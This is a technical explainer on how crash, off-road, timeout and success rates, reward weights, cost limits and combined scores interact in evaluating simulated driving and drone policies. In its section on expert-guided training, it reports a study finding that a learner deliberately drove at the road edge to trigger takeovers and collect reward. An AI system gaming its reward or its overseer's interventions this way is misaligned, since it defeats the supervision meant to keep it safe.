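Suppose 85 of 100 episodes end in arrival without incident. In 6 the car hits another vehicle, in 5 it leaves the road over a sidewalk, and in 4 it leaves the road over grass. The off-road rate is 9%. The broad crash rate is 11% because it also counts the sidewalk episodes, so the two rates add up to 20%, although only 15% of the episodes failed. The narrow crash rate, which covers only vehicles, is 6%, and adding it to the off-road rate gives the correct 15%.

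In general:

share with a crash or road departure = crash rate + off-road rate − share with both

If a paper gives only the crash rate and the off-road rate, a reader can't calculate exactly what share of runs had at least one of the two failures. With a crash rate of 11% and an off-road rate of 9%, that share could be anywhere from 11%, if every run that left the road also had a crash, to 20%, if none did.

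Cornelisse and colleagues also report the share of episodes in which the car reaches its goal without a collision or road departure, which helps show how often the two failures occur together. For the policy with 30 minutes of human data, that share is 96.8%, so 3.2% of episodes failed. Its collision rate of 2.0% and off-road rate of 1.4% add up to 3.4%, so a few episodes must have included both.

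SMART's crash and off-road rates, by contrast, add up to 5.5%, which is less than its failure rate of 34.6%. In most of the failed episodes, the car stayed on the road and didn't crash, but never reached the goal, so neither rate counted them.

### Recorded human drives also fail

If a tester replays the recorded human drive in place of the policy, both rates should be close to zero, because these drivers presumably had no accidents and stayed on the road. Sisask and colleagues report an off-road rate of 0.32% and a collision rate of 0.61% for human drives in Waymax. In PufferDrive, also on Waymo recordings, Cornelisse and colleagues measured an off-road rate of 0.8% and a collision rate of 0.0%.

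Sisask and colleagues do not explain the human failures. One possible cause is errors in the recordings. Waymax also measures how often a vehicle makes physically impossible movements, and this rate is 4.33% for the human drives and 0.10% for the learned policies. Since real cars drove these routes, either the recorded positions contain errors or Waymax's limits are too strict. Some drivers may also have actually left the road, for example by crossing a marked edge to enter a driveway.

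Recording errors may not explain these collisions, because PufferDrive detects none when everyone follows the recording. In Sisask and colleagues' Waymax tests, the other vehicles follow the IDM. If they also did so for the human drives, some may have hit the human-driven car, which was replayed from the recording and could not react to them. This would be the reverse of the rear-end problem in log replay. It remains a guess, because the two simulators may also differ in which scenes and kinds of contact they include.

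Very small shifts in position can change the human scores. Policies in PufferDrive choose from a fixed set of movements. When Cornelisse and colleagues rounded the human movements to the nearest ones in that set, the cars ended up about 10 centimetres from their recorded positions on average. The off-road rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the collision rate from 0.0% to 0.4%.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report a 2% off-road rate for replayed Waymo drives. They must have used a stricter test than MetaDrive's 4-metre rule, because a replayed car never strays from its own path and so can't break that rule. The off-road rate for human driving recorded by one company thus ranges from 0.32% to 2%, depending on the test and the selection of scenes.

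These scores limit what one can conclude from a low rate. Gigaflow has a collision rate of 0.43% in Waymax, below the human rate of 0.61%. The policy trained by self-play alone has an off-road rate of 0.6% in PufferDrive, below the human rate of 0.8%.

The human figures probably consist largely of measurement errors and harmless edge crossings, so the comparison doesn't show that either drives more safely than people do.

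Subtracting the human rate from the policy's rate can undercount the scenes where only the policy fails, because the two may fail in different scenes. Suppose the human drives fail the off-road test in 80 of 10,000 scenes and the policy fails it in 140. The policy alone fails in 60 scenes if its failures include all 80 of the human ones, and in 140 if the two sets don't overlap. A tester can find the actual number by replaying the human drives first, noting which scenes they fail, and reporting the policy's results on those scenes separately.

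## Why the three rates can move independently

Suppose every collision and every road departure ends the episode, and no episode counts towards two rates at once. Each episode then ends in exactly one of four ways, so:

success rate + crash rate + off-road rate + timeout rate = 1

The success, crash, off-road and timeout rates add up to 100%, so three of them can vary freely and together determine the fourth. If the crash rate falls by 5 percentage points, the other rates must rise by 5 points in total, but the whole increase could be in timeouts. If a paper reports only 70% success and 10% crashes, the car could have left the road in all of the remaining 20% of episodes, or stood still until time ran out in all of them.

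Even a strict success rate does not show how a policy fails. *InDRiVE* (2025) tests policies in CARLA's towns and counts an episode as a success only if the car arrives within the step limit without a collision, lane violation, wrong-way driving or road departure. It also reports a failure rate, but this is defined as 100% minus the success rate, so it does not distinguish between types of failure either.

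The rates can add up to more than 1 if the car keeps driving after a crash, as in MetaDrive's safety environment. In the MetaDrive tests in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), neither hitting a vehicle nor leaving the road ends the episode, so a single drive can count towards all three rates.

In some tests, the success rate falls by about as much as the off-road rate rises. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared five safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each with and without SRPL, an added network that predicts how many steps remain until the next collision or road departure. On Waymo scenes, the success and off-road rates of all ten policies add up to between 101% and 104%, so one rate nearly determines the other. On nuPlan scenes, the sum ranges from 81% to 103%. A policy trained there with a Lagrangian version of PPO left the road in 9% of scenes and arrived in 72%. One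 trained with OnCRPO, another safe algorithm, left the road slightly more often (11%) but arrived in 92%.

### Fewer road departures can mean more crashes

A policy that gets better at staying on the road can crash more often as a result, even if it gets no worse at avoiding collisions, because a car that slides off the road after 100 metres can't hit the barrier at 300 metres. Medical statisticians call this effect competing risks. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes models in which researchers follow each person only until the first of several events, so they can't observe the others.

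The calculation uses hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens to the cars that are still driving. With a crash hazard of 0.02 per road segment, a car that has got this far has about a 0.02% chance of crashing in the next hundredth of a segment. Let c be the crash hazard, r the off-road hazard and n the number of segments in the route. If both hazards are constant, both events end the episode and no car times out, then:

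1. The share of cars still driving after n segments is e^(−(c + r)n). This is the success rate.
2. All the other cars have failed. Crashes and road departures happen in the ratio c to r at every point of the route, so crashes make up c / (c + r) of the failures.
3. The crash rate is therefore c / (c + r) × (1 − e^(−(c + r)n)). The off-road rate has r instead of c on top of the fraction.

On a route of 10 segments, with a crash hazard of 0.02 and an off-road hazard of 0.08 per segment, the success rate is e^(−1), or 36.8%. Crashes are a fifth of the failures, so the crash rate is 12.6% and the off-road rate is 50.6%. If more training cuts the off-road hazard to 0.01 and leaves the crash hazard unchanged, the success rate rises to 74.1% and the off-road rate falls to 8.6%, but the crash rate rises to 17.3%.

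The crash rate rises because the cars drive further. They cover an average of 6.3 segments before the change and 8.6 after it, and multiplying each distance by the crash hazard of 0.02 gives the corresponding crash rate. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling*, a study of men with HIV, states the general rule that a factor can raise the risk of one event indirectly by lowering the hazards of competing events.

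By the same arithmetic, a bad policy can have a low crash rate. With an off-road hazard of 0.5, the success rate would be 0.6%, but the crash rate would be only 3.8%, because 95.6% of the cars would leave the road, most of them before they had driven far enough to hit anything.

How strong the effect is depends on what ends an episode:

| What ends the episode | Off-road hazard | Success | Crash | Off-road |
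|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or road departure | 0.08 | 36.8% | 12.6% | 50.6% |
| Crash or road departure | 0.01 | 74.1% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Road departure only | 0.08 | 44.9% | 12.6% | 55.1% |
| Road departure only | 0.01 | 90.5% | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Neither | 0.08 | 100% | 18.1% | 55.1% |
| Neither | 0.01 | 100% | 18.1% | 9.5% |

If neither a crash nor a road departure ends the episode, every car drives the whole route and the crash rate stays at 18.1%. MetaDrive's safety environment lets cars drive on after a crash but not after a road departure. Compared with ending the episode after either event, this doesn't change the crash rate, because a car that leaves the road still can't crash later. It raises the success rate, from 36.8% to 44.9% with the higher off-road hazard, because some cars now crash and still arrive.

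In practice, the hazards of crashing and leaving the road are neither constant nor independent. A cone in the lane raises both, and a policy that has stopped swerving may leave the road less often because it now hits the cone. Its crash rate would rise, as in the example above, but because it avoids obstacles less well. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester can divide the number of episodes with a crash by the total distance driven up to the first crash or the end of the episode. The result is 0.02 per segment both times in the example above, but it would rise for a policy that has started hitting cones.

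### MetaDrive's safe-exploration results

Li and colleagues compared seven learning methods in MetaDrive's safety environment. They reported reward, cost and success rate, but no crash or off-road rate.

Two methods use reward shaping, which subtracts the cost from the reward. Two use a Lagrangian penalty, which grows during training while the cost is above a set limit. CPO also trains under a cost limit. Behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method, learn only from the human recordings, without any practice in the simulator.

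The last column below is the cost divided by the reward, times 100. MetaDrive's reward is roughly one point per metre, so this is roughly the cost per 100 metres.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 327.13 ± 7.28 | 3.38 ± 0.60 | 80.1% ± 4.0 | 1.03 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 197.27 ± 16.24 | 3.33 ± 0.68 | 20.7% ± 5.2 | 1.69 |
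| SAC, Lagrangian | 324.23 ± 14.45 | 1.90 ± 0.44 | 71.4% ± 10.3 | 0.59 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 269.51 ± 22.54 | 1.82 ± 0.33 | 47.7% ± 11.4 | 0.68 |
| CPO | 194.06 ± 108.86 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 21.0% ± 29.0 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour cloning | 101.63 ± 16.06 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 1% ± 3 | 0.98 |
| CQL | 156.4 ± 31.94 | 6.82 ± 5.1 | 11% ± 7 | 4.36 |

Cost and success are only loosely related here. The two reward-shaped methods, SAC and PPO, have almost the same cost, but SAC reaches the destination about four times as often. CPO and reward-shaped PPO both reach it in about 21% of episodes, but CPO has half the cost. These comparisons don't account for variation between training seeds.

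Behaviour cloning has the lowest cost but almost never reaches its destination. Its reward is less than a third of reward-shaped SAC's, so it presumably covers less than a third of the distance and meets fewer obstacles. Per point of reward, the two are about equally crash-prone, with a cost of 0.0098 for cloning and 0.0103 for reward-shaped SAC. Lagrangian SAC moves from fourth place to first when the policies are ranked by cost per point of reward instead of by cost alone.

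The least serious of this proxy's weaknesses is that reward only approximates distance. If we remove the speed bonus and the final reward, and assume that every failure lost 5 points, the estimated distances are about 102 metres for cloning and 306 for reward-shaped SAC. The costs per 100 metres are then 0.98 and 1.10, which are still close.

A bigger problem is that cost counts time steps rather than episodes. An average cost of 1.00 could come from one step of contact in every episode, which is a crash rate of 100%, or from 30 steps of contact in one episode out of 30, which is a crash rate of about 3%.

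The comparison also depends on whether leaving the road counts toward the cost. The MetaDrive paper lists costs for collisions with vehicles, obstacles, sidewalks and buildings, but the simulator's published cost code also uses its off-road test. If the version used for the table added 1 for leaving the road, and the cloned policy left the road in nearly all its failed episodes, those departures alone would account for its cost of 1.00, and it might hardly have hit anything. For reward-shaped SAC, which failed in 20% of its episodes, departures could explain at most about 0.2 of the 3.38. It would then be wrong to call the two policies equally crash-prone. Settling the question would require separate counts of collisions and road departures.

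### Timeouts in a room with 37 obstacles

A policy can also crash less because it finishes fewer of its episodes. For example, Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, trained a policy to steer a simulated four-rotor drone through a closed room to a goal. The drone had one to four depth cameras, which measure the distance to whatever is in view. In each of 1,000 test episodes, the simulator placed 37 obstacles at random and drew a new camera arrangement. An episode was a success if the drone came within 1 metre of the goal, a crash if it hit something, and a timeout otherwise. There is no road to leave, so the success, crash and timeout rates sum to 1.

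Rehberg and Alexis then removed two parts of their method to see what each contributed. The first is a mask that marks which directions the cameras cover. The second is an extra training objective that makes the network reconstruct the distance image and the mask from its internal summary of them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published crash and success rates.

| Version | Crash | Success | Timeout | Crashes among episodes that did not time out |
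|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8% | 88% | 4% | 8.3% |
| Without mask or extra objective | 12% | 76% | 12% | 13.6% |
| With mask, without extra objective | 10% | 66% | 24% | 13.2% |

The version that keeps the mask has a lower crash rate than the one without either part, but it also succeeds less often, because 24% of its episodes time out. Among episodes that did not time out, the two versions crash about equally often, at 13.2% and 13.6%. The lower crash rate is therefore weak evidence of better obstacle avoidance, since a drone that ran out of time might have crashed if it had been allowed to continue.

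The rates don't show whether the drones were hovering, circling or flying slowly when time ran out. Some cautious behavior also takes time by design. For example, in a real hallway, a drone whose only camera pointed away from the goal turned on the spot before it moved off.

Adding cameras improved all the rates together. Going from one camera to four cut the full method's crash rate from 13% to 4% of episodes and its timeout rate from 9% to 2%. Seeing more of the room helps the drone both avoid obstacles and find a way past them.

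The identity can also be used to work out a rate that a comparison leaves out. Rehberg and Alexis compared their policy with an earlier flight controller that had a similar published success rate and a crash rate 6 points lower. If the earlier controller's episodes could end only in the same three ways, its timeout rate must have been about 6 points higher. The extra timeouts don't make it a worse controller, since a timeout usually does less damage than a crash. The comparison is only approximate, because the two tests used different software and environments.

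### Fine-tuning the SMART driving model

The imitation model SMART learns to predict the next movement in recorded human driving. In fine-tuning, the model drives in simulation and is trained to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues tested versions with and without fine-tuning on 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes under log replay. Each table cell gives the rate without fine-tuning, then with it. A clean arrival has no collision or road departure.

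| Human data | Route completion | Collisions | Off-road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57.7% → 68.5% | 32.0% → 33.3% | 18.6% → 27.3% | 24.6% → 21.6% |
| 30 minutes | 76.9% → 80.4% | 17.9% → 23.3% | 16.8% → 26.4% | 37.9% → 31.1% |
| 3 hours | 81.5% → 85.7% | 11.4% → 14.1% | 4.5% → 8.9% | 51.8% → 48.1% |
| 30 hours | 85.4% → 89.4% | 6.8% → 6.9% | 1.6% → 2.8% | 60.1% → 58.6% |

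With every amount of data, the fine-tuned model gets further along the route but also collides and leaves the road more often, and it makes fewer clean arrivals. If a paper reports only one measure, the choice between route completion and clean arrivals determines whether fine-tuning appears to help.

This is partly because the fine-tuned models drive farther. With 10 minutes of data, collisions rise by 4% in relative terms while route completion rises by 19%, so the fine-tuned model collides less per unit of route. This is also true with 30 hours, by a small margin. With 30 minutes and 3 hours, collisions rise faster than completion, and road departures rise faster than completion with every amount of data. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made these models more likely to leave the road over a given distance.

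The pattern reverses for models trained on the full 52 days of recordings. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, fine-tuning reduced collisions from 7.9% to 5.4% and raised clean arrivals from 38.3% to 43.3%. More data may be the reason, but other researchers had trained these models, and the test scenes were also different.

### Timid, fast and swerving policies

An overly cautious policy stops or crawls when it meets an obstacle. It crashes and leaves the road less often but times out more, so its success rate usually falls too. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe this as a known problem in safe reinforcement learning. One suspected cause they give is that bad experiences early in training can keep a policy from exploring for a long time afterwards.

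The SRPL experiments contain a probable example of the rates moving independently. When Lagrangian PPO was trained on Waymo scenes and tested on nuPlan, adding SRPL cut the average cost from 2.85 to 1.61 and the off-road rate from 10% to 4%, but the success rate also fell, from 65% to 49%. At least 47% of the episodes with SRPL therefore ended with neither an arrival nor a road departure. Most of these were probably timeouts rather than crashes. Each step of contact costs 2, and the standard deviation of the cost is 6.71, so some cars must have stayed in contact for many steps, evidently without the collision ending the episode.

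A policy can trade success for lower cost without being overly cautious. With CPO on Waymo, SRPL cut the cost from 2.00 to 1.52 and the success rate from 88% to 82%, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya call conservative behaviour. But the off-road rate also rose from 16% to 21%, nearly as much as the success rate fell. If the policy had only become too cautious, we would expect it to time out more often rather than leave the road more often.

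A fast policy rarely times out and spends less time in traffic, but it has less time to react. Reinforcement learning encourages speed even without a speed bonus, because it usually discounts later rewards. In the work of Cornelisse and colleagues, episodes averaged 38 steps for policies trained by self-play alone and 64 for those trained with human data. With their discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64.

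The fast policy, trained by self-play alone, completed 100.0% of its routes on average. With 30 minutes of human data added, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the off-road rate rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The human data may explain the rise, since replayed human drives fail the same off-road test in about 1% of scenes, and a policy that imitates human paths may copy their harmless crossings of the road edge.

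Swerving around an obstacle can lower the crash rate but raise the off-road rate, because the policy may leave the road. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their fast policy swerved around replayed cars yet left the road less often than the policies that used human data. Whether a swerving policy stays on the road depends partly on how much room there is beside the obstacle and how precisely the policy steers.

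One policy in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's Waymo results fits the swerving pattern. It was trained with TRPOPID, another safe algorithm, and had the lowest cost of the five policies without SRPL (1.15), but also the highest off-road rate (36%) and the lowest success rate (67%). Each step off the road adds 2 to the cost, so leaving the road accounts for at least 0.72 of this policy's cost and collisions for at most 0.43. Collisions account for up to 1.68 of the CPO policy's cost.

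Competing risks could also produce the same numbers. The TRPOPID policy may have run off the road before it met other cars, rather than while swerving to avoid them. A tester could check by recording the distance to the nearest vehicle or obstacle whenever the car left the road.

The rates can move in opposite directions even when the policy stays the same and only the traffic changes. *DriveZero* (2026) reports scores for the policy DriveRL on difficult nuPlan scenes, where higher scores are better. When reactive traffic replaced traffic that ignores the ego vehicle, the collision score fell from 98.90 to 97.43, while the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 98.90 to 99.26. The policy also made less progress, perhaps because reactive cars held it up. These differences are small. If the set has 272 scenes, a number that fits all four scores, the rise in the drivable-area score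 comes from a single scene. On a random selection of nuPlan scenes, both scores rose with reactive traffic.

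## Costs, reward weights and combined scores

Training a policy and ranking policies on a leaderboard both require a single number. Calculating it means deciding how much each kind of failure counts, for example how many metres of progress make up for a collision.

### The price of a crash in the reward

Written as a formula, the reward that Li and colleagues use in MetaDrive is, at each time step:

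R = R_disp + 0.1 × v / v_max + R_term

R_disp is the distance gained in metres, v is the speed and v_max is 80 km/h. R_term is zero until the last step, when it becomes +10 for arrival or −5 for a crash or road departure and replaces the other two terms.

PGDrive's reward has the same structure, with a v_max of 120 km/h. Li and colleagues gave +20 for arrival, −10 for a crash and −5 for leaving the road. They also penalized abrupt steering slightly, and more at higher speeds, to stop the car from swaying.

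These penalties are small compared with the total reward. The SAC policy with reward shaping earned about 327 points per episode in MetaDrive's safety environment, and 5 points is 1.5% of that. This compares only the sizes, because crashes in that environment add to the cost instead of triggering the −5 penalty. The standard deviation of the total was 7 points, so a difference of 5 would be hard to notice.

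Published results confirm that total reward is a poor guide to crashes. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) report a total reward of 335 for PPO with reward shaping and 352 for SAC with a Lagrangian penalty. The rewards differ by 5%, but PPO's cost was 3.41 per episode and SAC's was 0.72.

When a crash ends the episode, the main penalty is the lost reward for the rest of the route. On a 300-metre route, a crash halfway lowers the score by about 172 points, of which 157 are for the metres not driven. The same crash 10 metres before the destination lowers it by about 25 points.

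Even so, the reward can favour reckless driving. Suppose two stationary cars leave a narrow gap 100 metres before the destination. If the policy stops for good, it earns nothing more. If it gets through, it earns about 114.5 points, and if it crashes, it loses 5. With a probability p of getting through, trying pays off on average if:

p × 114.5 > (1 − p) × 5

This holds for any p above about 4%, so a policy that maximizes this reward should drive at the gap even if it would crash 95 times out of 100. Discounting later rewards by 1% per step raises the threshold to about 7% at 36 km/h. Without discounting, PGDrive's weights give a threshold of 7.5%. An example configuration in DI-engine's documentation sets the penalty for hitting a vehicle to 40, which gives a threshold of 26%. The penalty would have to be about 1,030 points to make the policy wait unless it has a 90% chance of getting through.

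Raising a penalty does not always reduce failures further. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own penalty weights, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and let the policy observe them. Cars with a very low off-road weight left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suspect that a car gains so little by hitting the road edge that a modest penalty is enough to prevent it.

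Collisions also depend on the other driver's collision weight. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A researcher who doesn't know the right price for a collision can set a limit on collisions instead. If R is now the total reward of an episode, C its total cost (1 per time step of collision) and E the average over episodes, the constrained problem is:

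maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The threshold d was 3 in the PGDrive experiments and 1 in MetaDrive's. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R − λ(C − d)]

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, in reward points. If the average cost is above d, raising λ lowers the whole expression, so the minimization pushes the price up. If the cost is below d, the minimization pushes the price down towards zero. Training repeats these steps:

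1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records their rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm subtracts d from the average cost, multiplies the result by a small learning rate and adds it to λ. If λ would become negative, it stays at zero.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase R − λC. In PGDrive's version, a separate network estimates the future cost for this purpose.

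For example, suppose λ is 2, the average cost is 4 and d is 1. With MetaDrive's learning rate of 0.01, λ rises to 2.03. Scraping a barrier for one time step is then worthwhile if it gains the car more than about two metres. If the average cost stays above d for many more batches, λ may reach 20, and the same scrape would have to gain the car about 20 metres. Reward shaping instead keeps the weight on cost fixed throughout training.

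Because λ accumulates past violations, it can keep rising until the policy is far more cautious than the limit requires, then fall until the policy is reckless again. To reduce these swings in SAC, Li and colleagues used a PID controller, which also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast that excess is changing.

In PGDrive, the Lagrangian method cut the test cost by about half compared with reward shaping, but it did not guarantee that the cost would stay within the limit at test time. In MetaDrive, the two Lagrangian policies and the CPO policy, all trained with a cost limit of 1, had test costs between 1.71 and 1.90. The algorithms enforce the limit only approximately, and only on the training scenes.

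### What an average limit allows

Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee a low crash rate either, because cost counts time steps of contact rather than episodes with a crash. With a limit of d = 1, a policy may touch something briefly in every episode. It may also scrape along a barrier for ten seconds, or hit dozens of cones, in one episode out of 100 if it touches nothing in the other 99. At most a fraction d/k of episodes can have a cost of k or more, so with k = 1, the crash rate can't exceed the average cost. A limit of 0.1 therefore keeps the crash rate at or below 10%, but a limit of 1 or more doesn't restrict it.

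To limit the crash rate directly, a researcher could count only the first time step of contact in each episode. The average cost per episode would then equal the crash rate. But once the car had hit one cone, the policy would have no incentive to avoid the next one.

The same cost limit also means different things in different papers. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), the cost rises by 1 for each time step in which the car collides or is off the road. The policy reached its destination in all ten test drives on the road it had trained on, with an average cost of 2.2. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses offline MetaDrive tasks whose safety criteria also include speeding, so a policy can violate them without colliding or leaving its lane.

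### Collisions during training

Test results do not include crashes that happened during training. In a simulator, those crashes only waste computing time, but on a real vehicle they would be accidents. Human-in-the-loop methods try to prevent them by having a supervisor take over the driving.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, first used a trained policy as the supervisor. Their method, EGPO, works as follows:

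1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The expert policy calculates how likely it would be to choose that action itself.
3. If the likelihood is above a threshold η, the car carries out the learner's action. Otherwise the expert takes over and demonstrates its own.
4. The learner trains on both kinds of driving, and a Lagrangian penalty limits how often it causes a takeover.

The last step constrains takeovers rather than collisions. Without this constraint, the learner drove straight at the road edge to make the expert take over, because it then earned reward for the expert's good driving. When tested without the expert, that learner never reached its destination.

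This failed policy had an average cost of 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its leaving the road. Road departures therefore evidently added 1 to MetaDrive's cost at the time, either directly or through contact with the sidewalk. They may also account for most of the behaviour-cloning policy's cost in MetaDrive's safe-exploration table.

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO on 100 scenes and tested it on 50 others, with five training seeds. With the constraint, EGPO reached its destination in 85% of test episodes, with a cost of 0.56, compared with 86% and a cost of 1.26 for the expert. Replacing the PID controller with the ordinary update of λ reduced EGPO's success rate to 67%.

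They also prove an upper bound on the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps discounted:

ε / (1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the expert's highest chance of an unsafe action per step, γ is the discount factor and K measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts. The bound is loose. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, which is a quarter of the full range of steering and throttle, it allows 12 unsafe steps, compared with a bound of 0.1 for the expert driving alone.

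The expert also learned to drive by trial and error, and EGPO's count excludes the collisions from that long training run. Using a human supervisor avoids this problem. In a small trial on a single map, a person supervised EGPO for 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of 6.14. The policy then succeeded in 90% of test episodes. Lagrangian SAC succeeded in 94%, but only after 185,000 steps and a training cost of 452.5.

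Li, Peng and Zhou developed this into Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which uses neither the simulator's reward nor its cost. A person with a steering wheel takes over when the car is about to do something dangerous. The algorithm learns to assign a higher value to the person's action than to the one it replaced. Each takeover also adds a penalty, which is larger the further the learner's action was from the person's. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of them.

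*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) simplifies the learning rule. Its method, PVP, assigns a value of +1 to each human action and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads these values to earlier situations. The paper also tests HACO, this time with a keyboard, and TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm PVP builds on. The collision counts below are total training costs, and the rate per 1,000 steps is calculated from them.

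| Method | Training steps | Training collisions | Per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| HACO, steering wheel | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |

HACO with a steering wheel had about 92 times fewer training collisions than SAC. It trained for 33 times fewer steps, which accounts for most of the difference, and had 2.8 times fewer collisions per step. PVP collided slightly more often per step than TD3. The per-step rates make SAC and TD3 look somewhat better than they should, because they include many steps driven by policies that had already learned a lot. The total number of collisions is more useful to someone who wants a working policy with as few accidents as possible, and human supervision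 greatly reduced that total.

HACO's finished policy was no safer than SAC's, with a test cost of 0.79 compared with 0.73 for SAC. Li, Peng and Zhou also found that HACO's policy drove slowly and often yielded at intersections, probably because people tend to brake when they rescue the car.

HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 14% between the two papers. The keyboard, the person and chance could each have contributed. The keyboard result has no standard deviation, so it probably comes from a single run. Chance alone can change results a lot in MetaDrive. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, two groups of policies trained with identical settings differed by 11.5 percentage points in their rate of catastrophic failures. The PVP results are somewhat optimistic because they give the test performance of the best version saved during training.

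According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), results with real people vary significantly between trials, so its experiments use trained policies as supervisors. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) also uses a trained supervisor in MetaDrive, a PPO expert that succeeds in about 80% of episodes and crashes in about 10%. Trained supervisors make the experiments easier to repeat, but this approach leaves out human reaction times and again does not count the collisions the expert had during training.

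Other recent work also trains policies under human supervision. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) does so for 20,000 steps, half as many as PVP. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), people use a steering wheel to supervise training in 20 scenes, and the evaluation reports total training cost separately from cost per test episode.

Costs from different papers are hard to compare even for the same algorithm. SAC with reward shaping had a test cost of 8.68 and a success rate of 68% in the EGPO paper, 3.38 and 80% in the MetaDrive paper, and 0.73 and 82% in the HACO paper. The main reason may be that it trained for about 200,000 steps in EGPO's comparison and a million in HACO's. If so, the later part of training reduced collisions much more than it increased arrivals. The CPO result is identical in all three papers, so at least two of them evidently reused it.

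### Combined scores

Leaderboards fold the failures into one number after the drive. Version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard ranks policies by the driving score:

driving score = average over routes of (route completion × penalty)

The penalty starts at 1 on each route. Each collision multiplies it by 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a fixed object. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.70, and ignoring a stop sign by 0.80. Distance driven off the road doesn't count towards route completion.

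NAVSIM tests a four-second plan from a recorded traffic situation. Its original planner score is:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle or person, 0.5 after one with a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. In the bracket, EP is progress compared with a reference planner, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a projected collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. NAVSIM then averages the score over all scenes. Its second version adds terms, including multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights.

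Policies with very different crash rates can have the same score:

| Benchmark | What happens in 100 drives | Score | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Completes every route, hits one vehicle in 25 | 0.90 | 25% |
| CARLA | Hits nothing, gets stuck halfway in 20 | 0.90 | 0% |
| NAVSIM | Hits a vehicle in 10, otherwise perfect | 0.90 | 10% |
| NAVSIM | Hits nothing, makes 76% of the reference progress | 0.90 | 0% |

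Sisask and colleagues tested two policies on the CARLA Leaderboard's routes, one using a Deep Sets network and the other a Transformer. The scores below are out of 100, and the infractions are presumably per kilometre, the Leaderboard's usual unit.

| Measure | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 |
| Route completion | 56% | 84% |
| Average penalty factor | 0.60 | 0.41 |
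| Collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Off-road infractions | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| Red lights | 1.18 | 2.20 |

Deep Sets and Transformer have practically equal scores, although Deep Sets hit other vehicles eight times as often. Transformer lost its advantage mainly through red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of these and estimate that about 84% came from a difference in rules. In those cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which their training environment allowed but CARLA penalized.

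Combined scores give competitions a single ranking and researchers a rule for choosing among hundreds of saved policies. A score fixed in advance also stops authors from picking whichever rate favours their method. NAVSIM's score uses multiplication, so no amount of comfort or progress can make up for hitting a vehicle in the same scene, as it could in a simple weighted sum.

But this safeguard applies only within a scene. When the benchmark averages over scenes, good drives can offset crashes. In the NAVSIM example, crashing in 10% of scenes lowers the average score as much as making 24% less progress in every scene, a trade-off few people would knowingly accept for a car on a public road.

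CARLA's multiplication of route completion by infraction penalties can reward stopping early. A policy that stops for good after 70% of a route scores 0.70, while one that hits a vehicle and then finishes the route scores 0.60. A policy can therefore score higher by stopping near a difficult junction than by continuing, even though a stationary car in traffic is unsafe.

A benchmark could exclude every policy above a maximum crash rate, then rank the rest by success rate, which avoids having to weigh crashes against successes. This is the constrained problem again, with the limit on the crash rate instead of the average cost. Someone has to choose the limit, but it is easier to understand and dispute than a factor of 0.60. Readers can also apply their own limit if a paper publishes the separate rates alongside the score, as Sisask and colleagues do for CARLA.

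## How obstacle density changes the rates

A policy that stays below a maximum crash rate on a nearly empty road may exceed it on one with many obstacles, so a crash rate means little without the obstacle density of the test scenes. The simulator setting is not a reliable substitute for that density.

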